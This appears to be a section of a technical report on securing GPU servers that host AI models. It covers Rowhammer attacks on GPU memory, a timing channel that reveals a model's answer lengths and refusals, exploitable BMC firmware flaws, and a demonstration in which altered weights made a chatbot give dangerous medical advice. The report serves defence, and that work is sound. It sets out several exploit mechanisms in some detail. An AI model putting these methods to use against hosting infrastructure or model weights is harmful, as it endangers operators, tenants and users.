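The researchers counted flips with ECC off to estimate what ECC would miss. Across the four GPUs, 387 of the 16-byte blocks had two flips and two blocks had three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly presents these as errors that occurred with ECC on.

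The researchers could turn ECC on only for the A6000, which they owned, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three GPUs didn't allow it. With ECC on, four banks of the A6000 produced 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption. The A6000 is also the only GPU on which they showed that the attack gave root access with ECC on, as The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) states. The Next Web incorrectly reports this result for all four GPUs.

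An uncorrectable error stops every program on these GPUs and requires a reset. The attack caused about one such error per hour. If a cloud operator takes 0.3 hours to restore a server, an attacker could keep the GPU offline for about 5.5 hours a day. Each error also makes the GPU replace the damaged row with one of the eight spare rows in its bank. The A6000 ran out of spares within 18 hours and marked itself as defective, which would entitle its owner to a replacement.

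The researchers also took over the host in two ways with ECC on:

- The silent corruption involved three flips. ECC reported a successful correction, so the attacker's program kept running and could use the GPUBreach method. This gave root access even with the IOMMU on.
- After an uncorrectable error, programs on the GPU keep running for about 10 milliseconds. The attack needed less than one millisecond to give its own process root privileges, but only with the IOMMU off. The researchers also assumed that the attacker already knew where the kernel stored those privileges.

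Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes. The researchers assumed that the attacker was the GPU's only user, because other programs would make memory addresses harder to predict.

Root access with both protections on depends on a single error on one GPU. But the four banks make up only about 1% of that GPU's memory, so the rest may well contain more such errors.

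### NVIDIA's advice before and after

After the GPUHammer attack, NVIDIA advised owners to turn on system-level ECC on GPUs from Volta to Blackwell, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. Some Hopper and Blackwell GPUs also have always-on ECC inside the memory chips.

The researchers reported GPUThor to NVIDIA in April 2026, and NVIDIA published a new notice in August. OSG (2026), a US consortium that pools computers for research, summarizes the notice. NVIDIA no longer treats ECC as sufficient by itself. It recommends combining ECC with the IOMMU, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, reviewing how tenants share GPUs, and using data-center products where security matters most. A driver update can't fully fix the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

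NVIDIA also says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. This is true for the attack that uses uncorrectable errors, but not for the one that uses silent corruption.

The researchers planned to release their code on November 15, 2026. By early December, there appeared to be no news reports of its use in a real attack. Operators should still assume attackers have it, especially since the GPUBreach code it builds on was already public.

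### Which GPUs are affected

Researchers have demonstrated flips only on Ampere GPUs with GDDR6 memory: the four workstation models and the consumer RTX 3060. Lin and colleagues got no flips when they tried GPUThor on the A10, the L4, the L40, the RTX 4090, several other Ada workstation GPUs and the A30. The A10 result is surprising because that data-center GPU also uses GDDR6 and has the same GA102 chip as the A6000. Operators can't tell whether a particular model is vulnerable from an inventory that lists only the GPU generation or the memory type.

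These results are reassuring but not conclusive. The researchers tested only 1 GB of memory on each of these GPUs, with a pattern they had designed for the TRR in the vulnerable models. Other GPUs may need a different pattern.

Most large models run on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), such as the A100 and H100. Nobody has shown a Rowhammer attack on one of these GPUs, but Olgun and colleagues flipped bits in HBM2 chips on a laboratory test board in 2023, so this type of memory isn't immune.

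The GPUThor paper argues that silent corruption would still allow a takeover on the A100, because its ECC has the same limits. This argument is an inference about what three flips would do and isn't evidence that an attacker can cause them. The A30, which has the same GA100 chip as the A100 and also uses HBM, showed no flips. The A100 and later data-center GPUs can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, which would make it harder for a hostile tenant to crash everyone else's work.

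### Leaks between separate GPUs

Giving each tenant a whole GPU doesn't stop every leak. Song, Cao and colleagues showed that a program on one GPU can learn about a language model on another without access to its memory (*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, 2026).

Both GPUs use the server's main memory through the same memory controller. The attacker's program repeatedly reads its own data there and times each read. When the other GPU writes to many different pages of main memory, its IOMMU has to look up many addresses, and those lookups delay the attacker's reads. In one test, the delay was 80 nanoseconds. It disappeared when the researchers switched the IOMMU off.

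That conflicts with the defense against Rowhammer, which needs the IOMMU on. Operators should leave it on, because an attacker's control of the host is far more dangerous than this leak.

On servers with Blackwell GPUs, the attacker could estimate the length of each answer almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.99). For models that give much shorter answers when they refuse a request, the attacker could also detect refusals with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%. Even this information could be sensitive for a service that handles medical or legal questions.

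The attack worked on about two-thirds of newly started models, and only when the model continually moved data to main memory. A common production setup, which combines the vLLM and LMCache software, sent data in short bursts and didn't leak measurably.

Two cooperating programs could also use the delays to send each other 20 bits per second. At that rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take 13 seconds, but a terabyte of model weights would take more than 12,000 years.

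Song and colleagues found two defenses that left the attacker doing no better than guessing. Software can make its memory use look the same whatever the model is doing, or the operator can place tenants on GPUs that use different memory controllers. In a server with two CPUs, each CPU normally has its own memory controller.

### When to share

Whether tenants may share a GPU depends on who wrote the code that runs on it, what type of memory it has, and how much harm a leak would do.

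Programs from one team can share any GPU by time-slicing or MPS if they are all allowed to see the same data. The team should still treat downloaded code as untrusted.

Customers who don't trust one another should not share a GDDR6 workstation GPU, even with ECC on. The GPUThor researchers give the same advice, according to The Next Web. None of the four workstation GPUs they attacked supports MIG. Each customer should get a whole GPU inside a virtual machine, with the IOMMU on.

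On data-center GPUs with HBM, MIG combined with separate virtual machines is reasonable for ordinary commercial work. Time-slicing and MPS are harder to justify between unrelated tenants, because a single driver flaw could expose everyone's data. Nobody has published a Rowhammer test against MIG, so the owner of very valuable weights should pay for whole GPUs. If the length of the model's answers is also secret, the owner should pay for the whole server.

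| Measure | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| ECC on | All GPU Rowhammer attacks before GPUThor | On GDDR6, 6.25% of the memory (3 GB of 48) and up to 10% of the speed |
| IOMMU on | GeForge, GDDRHammer and GPUThor's attack through uncorrectable errors | Possibly slower transfers, and the timing leak between GPUs |
| A whole GPU per customer | Flips in another customer's data | Up to four GPUs instead of one for customers who each need a quarter |
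| Separate memory controllers | The timing leak | Often only two customers per server |

An operator that gives each customer a whole GPU can reduce the cost by assigning small GPUs to small customers, or by running customers one after another on the same GPU, with a GPU reset between them.

Monitoring works only with ECC on, because otherwise the GPU has no corrected errors to count. The operator should track corrected errors, uncorrectable errors, replaced rows and unexpected resets on each GPU. The four-day search that precedes a GPUThor attack would probably cause many corrected errors, which would give the operator time to react. With ECC off, the whole attack takes about a minute.

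The corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. The A6000 produced up to 1,501 bit flips per hour with ECC off, and at a similar rate the counter could become unreliable within two or three hours. A daily check might miss most of the attack, so the operator should read the counter every few minutes and set an alarm on how fast it rises. Silent corruption doesn't cause the GPU to replace a row, so an unchanged count of replaced rows doesn't rule it out.

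The operator should also record these numbers before and after each rental. Replaced rows stay replaced after a reset, so one customer can use up the spares and leave the next with a GPU that is close to marking itself as defective.

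## Securing the management controllers

Customers who rent dedicated GPU servers can still share a management network with other tenants, as Express Computer's *A 20-year-old flaw just exposed thousands of data centers* points out. An intruder who takes over one server's management controller could then try to reach another customer's.

### What the controllers can do

The BMC gives remote control of a server, can start it from a virtual USB drive, and keeps running while the server is off. Someone who logs in to the BMC can do nearly everything a technician standing at the machine could.

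*Lights Out* (2026), a conference talk on BMC flaws, shows how a common BMC chip connects to the rest of the server. The chip reaches the network through a dedicated port and through a port it shares with the host. A further link, the KCS channel, carries commands from the host's operating system and requires no password, so anyone with root on the host can send commands to the BMC.

NVIDIA's HGX boards, which hold eight GPUs, have their own controller, the HGX management controller (HMC), in addition to the server's BMC. The HMC monitors the GPUs and handles their firmware updates. The BMC normally reaches it over an internal link, so an administrator's commands pass from the BMC to the HMC and then to the GPUs.

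Both controllers keep their firmware in their own flash memory, so malware there survives reinstalling the host's operating system and even replacing its disks. Security software on the host can't inspect what runs on the BMC. It can query the BMC's firmware version, but malicious firmware can return the version the administrator expects. Researchers have documented one such implant, iLOBleed, in the firmware of HPE's iLO 4 controllers and linked it to destructive attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026).

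### NVIDIA's study of BMC firmware

NVIDIA's own security researchers examined a BMC firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies many server makers. They presented the work in 2023. They had no source code, so they reverse-engineered the firmware from a device image. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits. The main classes were:

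| Class of flaw | What the researchers found | What an attacker needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks during login | Response times revealed valid usernames, and the BMC then sent out a password hash | Network access |
| Memory corruption | The login code copied unchecked input into a buffer of fixed size, which let the researchers run their own code | Network access |
| Badly stored secrets | The BMC kept encrypted passwords next to the keys that decrypt them | A BMC login |
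| Overpowered interfaces | One interface could read and change the memory of a running service | A BMC login |
| Access to the host | The BMC could write to the flash chip that holds the host's start-up firmware and settings | Control of the BMC |

The username leak came from a comparison that stopped at the first wrong character. A slightly slower reply meant more of the guess was correct, so an attacker could work out the name one character at a time. For a name of eight lowercase letters, that takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of up to 209 billion, though each guess must be repeated to get a reliable timing.

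The memory flaw was easy to exploit because the firmware lacked protections that ordinary operating systems have had for years, such as placing code at unpredictable addresses and blocking code on the stack from running.

The researchers then used the BMC's virtual screen and keyboard to change the host's boot loader settings and get a command line on the host without a password. Secure boot was off on that machine, but they also showed that the BMC could turn it off by writing to the host's flash. This weakens the host hardening described earlier, because a kernel that accepts only signed drivers relies on secure boot to protect the kernel itself.

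AMI patched the flaws and coordinated the fixes with its customers. NVIDIA published its own CVE entries in parallel so that owners of its systems could act sooner. A later flaw in the BMC of NVIDIA's DGX A100 server let an attacker run code without logging in. According to Eclypsium (2024), which sells security monitoring for hardware and firmware, the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 and NVIDIA fixed it in January 2024.

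### From the BMC to the GPU board

On February 28, 2025, NVIDIA released fixes for two flaws in eight-GPU Hopper HGX systems. GBHackers' *NVIDIA Issues Warning About Severe Security Flaws Enabling Code Attacks* (2025) describes both.

The first, CVE-2024-0114 (severity score 8.1), let someone with administrator rights on the BMC become an administrator on the HMC. On many HGX servers, the BMC's firmware comes from the server's manufacturer and the HMC's from NVIDIA, so a flaw in one company's product could give an attacker access to the other's. GBHackers adds that an attacker could run code on the GPUs and steal model weights. That is less certain, because a Hopper GPU still checks its firmware's signature at boot. An intruder on the HMC could more easily disrupt the GPUs than run altered firmware on them.

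The second flaw, CVE-2024-0141, is in the GPU's VBIOS and has a severity score of 6.8. A tenant with ordinary access to a GPU can stop it from working by writing harmful values to registers (small control memories in the chip) that software isn't supposed to use. GBHackers calls this VBIOS tampering, though the attack it describes doesn't replace the VBIOS. Putting the tenant in a virtual machine doesn't prevent the attack, because the tenant is allowed to send commands to the GPU. Firmware version 1.6.0 fixes both flaws.

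### Attacks in the wild and forged updates

Attackers have already exploited CVE-2024-54085, a BMC flaw that lets them bypass the login of AMI's MegaRAC firmware through its Redfish interface. It was the first BMC flaw on CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, according to PurePC's *Hakerzy mogą zainfekować płyty główne serwerów Supermicro nieusuwalnymi wirusami*.

Little is public about these attacks. *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* reports that Eclypsium considers Chinese espionage groups the most likely culprits. Eclypsium named five groups with a history of exploiting firmware or keeping long-term access to valuable targets, but that history doesn't tie them to these attacks. NVIDIA, AMD and Supermicro are among the manufacturers that use the affected product line. Operators still have to check each server model, because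 one manufacturer may use several kinds of BMC firmware.

The security company Binarly found a different weakness in Supermicro's BMCs, which accepted some altered firmware as genuine. A firmware image contains a table that lists its signed regions. To exploit CVE-2025-7937, an attacker places a second table ahead of the original and rearranges the image. The BMC then checks the signed bytes at their new location and accepts the update because they are unchanged, even though other parts of the image now contain malicious code. CVE-2025-6198 allows a similar attack on products with different checking code.

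CVE-2025-7937 let attackers bypass Supermicro's fix for an earlier flaw. Supermicro's next fix required each region to be at an approved position, but Binarly warned that this might not block every variant, as PurePC reports. Binarly later announced two more Supermicro flaws, CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007, that also let attackers install malicious firmware. There appear to be no public reports of attackers using any of these four flaws.

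### Changing a model's answers

In October 2026, Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated how an intruder below the operating system could alter an AI model. According to *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a CNN report published by Scripps News, the attacker generally needs access to a network that reaches either a BMC or a data processing unit (DPU), and certain security settings must be off. A DPU, such as NVIDIA's BlueField, is a network card with its own processors and operating system. It can read and write the host's memory by DMA.

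Eclypsium had already shown that such an attack can start from a DPU. Lyakhov, in *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, bypassed secure boot on a BlueField-3, installed malware that starts before the card's operating system, and then attacked the host's memory from the card.

After the researchers changed a model's weights in the October demonstration, the model gave a far higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another scenario, a model on the altered system told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to the hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user had no sign of it. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that Eclypsium also raised the subtler possibility that an attacker could make a model slightly more likely to write insecure code.

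CNN's report does not name any tool that detected the change. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), an announcement from Eclypsium, describes such a compromise as invisible to traditional security controls. Eclypsium sells monitoring for this hardware, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The claim is still plausible, because the attack changes the model in memory, and comparing the model's file on disk with a known hash would find nothing wrong.

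Two independent hardware experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. One, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks. NVIDIA replied that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory-access protections can block the attack.

The IOMMU is the main protection of that kind. But on many servers it depends on a setting in the start-up firmware, and NVIDIA's earlier study showed that a BMC can change such settings. An intruder who controlled both the BMC and the DPU might therefore be able to turn the IOMMU off at the next restart. The October demonstration started with protections already off, so it didn't test this.

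### Isolating the management network

Operators can secure the controllers in five steps, some of which need support from the hardware:

| Step | What settings and procedures can do | What needs hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolate the management network | Separate networks and firewall rules | A dedicated management port |
| 2. Replace shared passwords | All of it | Nothing |
| 3. Verify the firmware | Compare the versions that the controllers report | A way to read the flash without relying on the BMC |
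| 4. Check again between tenants | Remove accounts and restore settings | The same independent way to read the flash |
| 5. Recover | Clean firmware images and a tested plan | A protected copy and a chip that can restore it |

Isolation comes first because it helps even when no patch exists. Kerner's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that in August 2026, HD Moore of the security company runZero presented 123 mostly unpatched BMC vulnerabilities across eight vendors. Before this research, an attacker could get into about 12% of BMCs on companies' internal networks without cracking a password. With the new flaws, the share rose to roughly a third.

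One of these flaws is in OpenBMC, open-source firmware that NVIDIA uses in its BlueField cards. If an attacker requests an invalid privilege level during login, the BMC checks the login against a default key from OpenBMC's code instead of the user's password. Keeping the BMC on a network the attacker can't reach protects against this attack, even though a strong password doesn't.

Some BMCs end up on the wrong network by accident. If the BMC and the host share one port, the BMC can lose its configuration and then request an address on whatever network that port uses. A dedicated port makes this less likely. Even if all the BMCs are on one separate network, an intruder on one could attack the others, so in a cloud each BMC should accept connections only from the operator's management systems.

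Network isolation also doesn't cover the KCS channel inside the server. Customers who rent a whole physical server usually have root on it and can use the channel, so the operator should disable it wherever possible. Host monitoring tools that rely on the channel will then stop working.

### Replacing passwords

The operator should next give every controller its own password. The security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs that answered from the public internet, and 24,650 of them sent password-derived data before login, according to Help Net Security. This weakness, CVE-2013-4786, is part of the design of IPMI 2.0, an older management protocol. With just one reply, an attacker can test password guesses on their own computers, where the BMC can't count failed logins.

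About a third of the captured hashes came from passwords that Lava judged recoverable from public word lists or predictable factory formats. The unique password that Supermicro prints on each server is always ten capital letters, so there are 26¹⁰ (about 141 trillion) possibilities. Eight GPUs could try them all in an estimated hour. Lava used this method to recover the passwords of two BMCs at a US company that rents out GPU servers, and the company's policy permitted the test.

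A random password of 16 letters and digits has 62¹⁶ possibilities. At the same speed, trying them all would take about 39 billion years.

Turning IPMI off removes this weakness and many of those that Moore reported. Kerner recommends using Redfish instead and blocking IPMI on the network, in case the setting that disables it doesn't work as expected. Redfish needs patches too, since the AMI flaw that attackers exploited was in a Redfish interface.

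### Verifying the firmware, and again between tenants

The third step is to compare the controllers' firmware with known hashes from the vendor. The comparison should cover all the code in the flash, with the position of each region fixed in advance. Otherwise, it could repeat Supermicro's mistake of accepting the expected bytes even when they are in the wrong place. Settings and logs change during normal use, so the operator has to check those separately.

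The BMC can't be trusted to report the hash of its own firmware. A technician can read the flash chip with an external device, but that is slow across a large fleet. A separate security chip, like the external root of trust on some GPU boards, can check the flash at every start. Google's Titan chip, for example, holds a server in reset until it has verified its own firmware and then checked the flash that holds the host's start-up code, according to ACM Queue. A buyer should ask whether a similar chip checks the firmware of the BMC, the HMC and any DPU, because checking one of them doesn't protect the others.

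The operator should repeat these checks whenever a server changes hands. In 2019, Eclypsium disclosed a set of attacks called Cloudborne, in which malicious code that one tenant left in the BMC's firmware was still there for the next tenant. Reinstalling the firmware through the BMC may not remove such code, because malicious firmware could report success without installing anything. The operator should also look for unfamiliar BMC accounts and confirm that secure boot and the IOMMU are still on.

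### Planning for recovery

In 2018, the US standards agency NIST published *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193), which covers protecting firmware and important settings from unauthorized changes, detecting corruption, and restoring a good version. The guidelines apply to individual devices, so a server may be able to restore its start-up firmware but not its BMC's. Buyers should ask vendors which components meet the guidelines.

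Recovering a compromised controller requires a clean copy of the firmware that the controller cannot overwrite, and a trusted component that can install it. Keeping two copies in the same flash protects against a failed update, but malicious BMC firmware with write access to both could alter both. Without hardware support for recovery, a technician has to reprogram the chip or replace the board. If that takes 30 minutes per server, one technician would need 500 hours to repair a fleet of 1,000.

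The plan should therefore specify which servers to disconnect first and how many spare boards to keep. After restoring a controller, the operator should replace every password and key stored on it, reinstall the host, and treat any unprotected weights or customer data on that server as possibly stolen.

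## Turning on GPU confidential computing, and what it costs

Researchers proposed ways to hide GPU data from a machine's operator years before anyone could buy a GPU with that protection. Volos, Vaswani and Bruno (2018), in *Graviton*, proposed changing the GPU's command processor to let a program run in isolation from the driver, the operating system and the hypervisor. The design left the CPU and the GPU's cores and memory controller unchanged, but Volos and colleagues could only emulate the new features on NVIDIA GPUs. The overhead was 17% to 33%, mostly from encrypting traffic to and from the GPU. Jang, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs*, presented HIX, which instead changed the connection between the CPU and the GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, HIX did not protect against hardware attacks on the PCIe link or the GPU's memory.

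NVIDIA built a partial version of confidential computing for its Ampere GPUs, based on a feature that stops people from copying films during playback. It kept data secret but not code, and it didn't prevent anyone from altering either. The H100 was the first commercial GPU with full protection. NVIDIA released that protection for early access in July 2023.

### Switching the mode on

GPU confidential computing needs a confidential VM on the CPU, which Intel provides through TDX and AMD through SEV-SNP. The CPU gives each confidential VM its own temporary key, and the memory controller encrypts the VM's private memory with it. The operator assigns a whole GPU to the VM, and the kernel-mode driver runs inside the VM. An administrator with root on the host can therefore no longer read GPU memory by loading a different driver there.

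Setting up and ending a session takes seven steps, most of which Nertney and Mandakolathur describe:

1. The operator sets the GPU to confidential mode and resets it.
2. The GPU's firmware blocks the host from most of the GPU's registers and memory.
3. The hypervisor starts the confidential VM and assigns the GPU to it.
4. The driver inside the VM and the GPU agree on encryption keys.
5. The customer's software checks a signed report from the GPU.
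6. The customer marks the GPU as ready. CUDA programs can't run before this.
7. When the customer has finished, a reset deletes the keys and clears the GPU's memory.

The GPU also has a development mode, CC-DevTools, which encrypts traffic in the same way but leaves the performance counters on. Someone could use those counters to infer what a program is doing. The GPU's report shows which mode is active, so a customer can refuse to send real data to a GPU in development mode.

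By default, devices cannot reach the VM's private memory. They can use only pages that the VM has marked as shared, which the host can also read. This restriction should stop a compromised network card from changing a model's weights in main memory, an attack that Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated in October 2026.

### The 44 keys

The driver and the GSP agree on keys using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating hardware and setting up encrypted connections. SPDM uses a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties create a shared secret over a connection that others can read.

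In the simplest form of the exchange, the driver and the GSP start with the same large prime *p* and number *g*. The driver generates a secret number *a* and sends *g*^*a* mod *p*. The GSP generates a secret number *b* and sends *g*^*b* mod *p*. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, modulo *p*, so both get *g*^(*ab*) mod *p*. A host that records both messages cannot practically calculate this value. But the host could intercept the messages and run a separate exchange with each side, so the GPU also has to prove its identity with a certificate.

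The driver and the GPU then derive all their other keys from the shared secret. Gu and colleagues counted 44 on an H100:

| Part of the GPU | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) | 6 |
| SEC2 | Signed commands and encrypted data from programs and drivers (4), commands to clear memory (2) | 6 |
| Copy engines | Bulk data: 8 engines × 2 directions × 2 privilege levels | 32 |

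The GPU's copy engines move data in and out of its memory. Each has separate keys for ordinary programs and for the kernel-mode driver, so someone who steals a program's keys can't use them to forge the driver's messages.

The copy engines use AES-GCM, a standard encryption method, with 256-bit keys. AES-GCM combines each message *m* with a stream of random-looking bits *k*, so the encrypted message is *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different bits. The stream depends on the key and a 96-bit counter. If two messages used the same key and counter value, the streams would cancel out and *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ would equal *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂. Anyone who intercepted both encrypted messages could then see where the original messages differ.

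Both sides therefore increase the counter after every message. The receiver uses its own counter, not a value sent with the message, so an old message fails to decrypt if an attacker resends it. AES-GCM also attaches an authentication tag to each message. The receiver recalculates the tag and rejects the message if even one bit has changed.

### One block of weights on its way to the GPU

Suppose a program in the confidential VM loads a 64 MB block of a model's weights into the GPU:

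1. The program places the block in the VM's private memory, where the host can't read it.
2. The CUDA user-mode driver encrypts the block in pieces with a copy engine's key and calculates a tag for each piece.
3. The driver writes the encrypted pieces to a staging buffer in shared memory, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer. The host can read or alter this buffer, but it doesn't have the key.
4. The copy engine fetches the pieces over PCIe.
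5. The copy engine checks the tags and decrypts the pieces into the compute protected region, which covers most of the GPU's memory.
6. The GPU's computing units read the plaintext weights from there.

The CUDA user-mode driver is closed-source, so Gu and colleagues had to infer part of this sequence. They saw the driver collect the copy engines' keys and call encryption functions, but could not follow the data all the way. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found a matching pattern in the other direction, where copying 8.25 GiB out of a B200 caused 17,505 decryption calls of about 517 KB each. The 64 MB block would cross in about 124 pieces of that size. At the 9.64 GB/s they measured for transfers as large as the block, it would take 6.6 milliseconds.

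The weights then stay unencrypted in the GPU's memory. The H100's high-bandwidth memory is in the same package as the processor, so an attacker can't easily insert an interposer between them. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU for servers, has separate memory chips, and NVIDIA states that the GPU encrypts its traffic with them.

A program running on the GPU can't simply copy the weights out. Once a computing unit has accessed the protected region, the GPU blocks any attempt it makes to access unprotected memory and raises a fault. Copy engines can move data out, but they encrypt it first.

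### What the register firewall hides

A host normally reaches the GPU's registers through a 16 MB range of addresses called BAR0, and it can reach the GPU's memory through similar ranges. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks the host's access to the protected memory and most of the registers.

Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM and Ohio State University, tested this firewall for the study they presented at the MLSys conference in 2026. Their scanning program read BAR0 four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads in each mode:

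| Result of the read | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

Gu and colleagues say in their conference slides that the firewall hides 99.78% of control registers. That overstates the change, because most of those addresses returned errors even in normal mode. A fairer measure is the number of addresses that returned a value, which fell from about 333,000 to 1,042.

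The host needs some registers to manage the GPU, but NVIDIA has not published what all 1,042 fields do. Gu and colleagues want NVIDIA to explain them. The scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show which ones the host can also change.

### Six paths between the VM and the GPU

The same study examined how data moves between a confidential VM and a single H100. The researchers added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers and recorded every use of OpenSSL, the encryption library that CUDA relies on. They found six paths:

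| Path | What crosses it | What the host can still observe or change | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | The driver's requests and the GSP's replies | Message headers and positions in the queue | The type of some commands, and perhaps a way to repeat, skip or reorder them |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Small blocks of driver data | How long each transfer takes | The approximate size of the transfer |
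| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | A pointer that moves with each report | How often faults occur |
| Unified memory | Pages that move automatically between CPU and GPU memory | SEC2's queue and completion signals | Details of the setup, and perhaps a way to disrupt it |
| Memory clearing | Commands to erase freed GPU memory | The commands and completion signals | What the GPU erases and when, and perhaps a way to fake completion |
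| CUDA | Weights, prompts, results and GPU code | Unknown | Unknown |

On the command path, the driver encrypts the content of each message but not its header. Gu and colleagues extracted the codes for 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit and examined the shared memory from the hypervisor. The queue's list of addresses begins with its own address, which makes it easy to find. Each header contains the number of slots the message fills. When a message fills more than one slot, an observer can use that number to identify the command's type with high accuracy.

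The host can also change the pointers that mark the next message to read or write. Gu and colleagues warn that this could reorder commands or make the GPU skip or repeat some. They don't report an attack that made the GPU carry out a wrong command. If the encryption counters work as NVIDIA describes, a repeated or misplaced message should fail its check. The host might then only be able to cause a crash, which it can do anyway by cutting the power.

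The timing leak is small. Among 4,394 transfers during the life of one VM, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, but the researchers could not tell the smaller sizes apart. They suggest making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays.

On the unified-memory path, SEC2's queue is in unprotected memory, and the host could try to point it at a different list of commands. SEC2 verifies the signature on every command, so it should reject any the host wrote. The later stages of this path keep their queues in the GPU's protected memory or encrypt them.

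Memory clearing has a weakness that software alone may not be able to fix. SEC2 can decrypt data but can't encrypt it, so its "finished" signals are sent unencrypted. A host that forged one might get the driver to reuse memory before the GPU had erased it. The leftover data would probably stay inside the same customer's VM, because no other VM uses that GPU and the reset at the end clears the GPU's memory.

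The CUDA path matters most because the weights and prompts cross it. Gu and colleagues could list what needs protection there, including user data, GPU code and the settings for launching it, but could not check whether NVIDIA protects all of it, so customers have to trust NVIDIA on this. Their "unknown" means that they neither found a leak nor ruled one out.

The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA. They tested driver versions 550.54.15 and 570.86.15, so later versions may behave differently. NVIDIA already made one change during this period, giving the memory-clearing commands their own keys.

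### Protecting several GPUs at once

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. The first confidential-computing software for the H100 allowed only one GPU per confidential VM. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs in a server and their four NVLink switches to one VM.

Protected PCIe encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not traffic on the links between GPUs. NVIDIA left those links unencrypted to preserve speed. Other customers can't reach them, because one VM has all the GPUs and switches, but an attacker who could tap the links or switches inside the server could read whatever the GPUs send one another. NVIDIA says the mode requires an eight-GPU H100 or H200 system with driver release 570 and firmware 1.7.0 or later.

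Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware for NVLink:

| Mode | GPUs per confidential VM | CPU–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted | None |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell, multiple GPUs | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

Software support for NVLink encryption on Blackwell came later than the hardware. In the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user found that NVLink didn't appear in a confidential VM with eight GPUs. NVIDIA's B200 support was due in a later driver, and a user then confirmed that eight-GPU systems worked with release 590. According to the thread, encryption would run at close to full link speed. Asad and Grunseid measured an 11% to 18% loss of bandwidth between GPUs, depending on which part of the GPU did the copying. The delay for small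 writes rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

Confidential mode causes a bigger problem for models that span several servers. Clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly, but Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode blocks it. Data has to go from the GPU to its own CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and then to the other GPU, with encrypted staging buffers at both ends. They didn't measure the slowdown, but it could be large for a training run that uses thousands of GPUs.

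### Doing without staging buffers

Two newer standards could remove the need for staging buffers. With Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), the hardware at each end of a PCIe link encrypts the traffic. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) sets the rules for admitting a device to a confidential VM.

When the host assigns a GPU to the VM, a trusted component on the CPU side authenticates the GPU and collects evidence of its firmware. The VM examines that evidence and accepts or rejects the GPU. If the VM accepts it, the IOMMU lets the GPU read and write the VM's private memory directly. The CPU no longer has to encrypt each block and copy it to shared memory, because the PCIe hardware does the encryption.

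The drawback is that the VM has to trust the GPU more. Today, a GPU with compromised firmware can reach only the pages the VM has shared. With direct access, it might be able to read the VM's private memory.

Direct access requires a GPU and CPU that both support the new standards, and any PCIe switch between them must support IDE. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed direct access as an option for Blackwell in one part of their paper but described it as a future feature in another. The release notes for driver 590 still listed only staging buffers for Hopper and Blackwell, according to Gu and colleagues. Linux 6.19 added initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in February 2026. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support wasn't yet shipping for their system. A buyer who needs direct access should therefore ask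 for a demonstration on the exact server, CPU and driver version on offer.

### Which hardware supports the mode

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for running confidential containers on a cluster list support for the B200 with one or several GPUs, and for the RTX PRO 6000 with one. The supported CPUs are AMD's Milan and Genoa generations and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids. All GPUs on a host must be in confidential mode, so an operator can't split a server's GPUs between confidential and ordinary jobs.

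NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. NVIDIA describes the whole rack as a single protected environment. It encrypts traffic between CPUs, between GPUs, and between CPUs and GPUs, and it uses TDISP and IDE for other devices. This would raise the limit for one protected environment from eight GPUs to 72.

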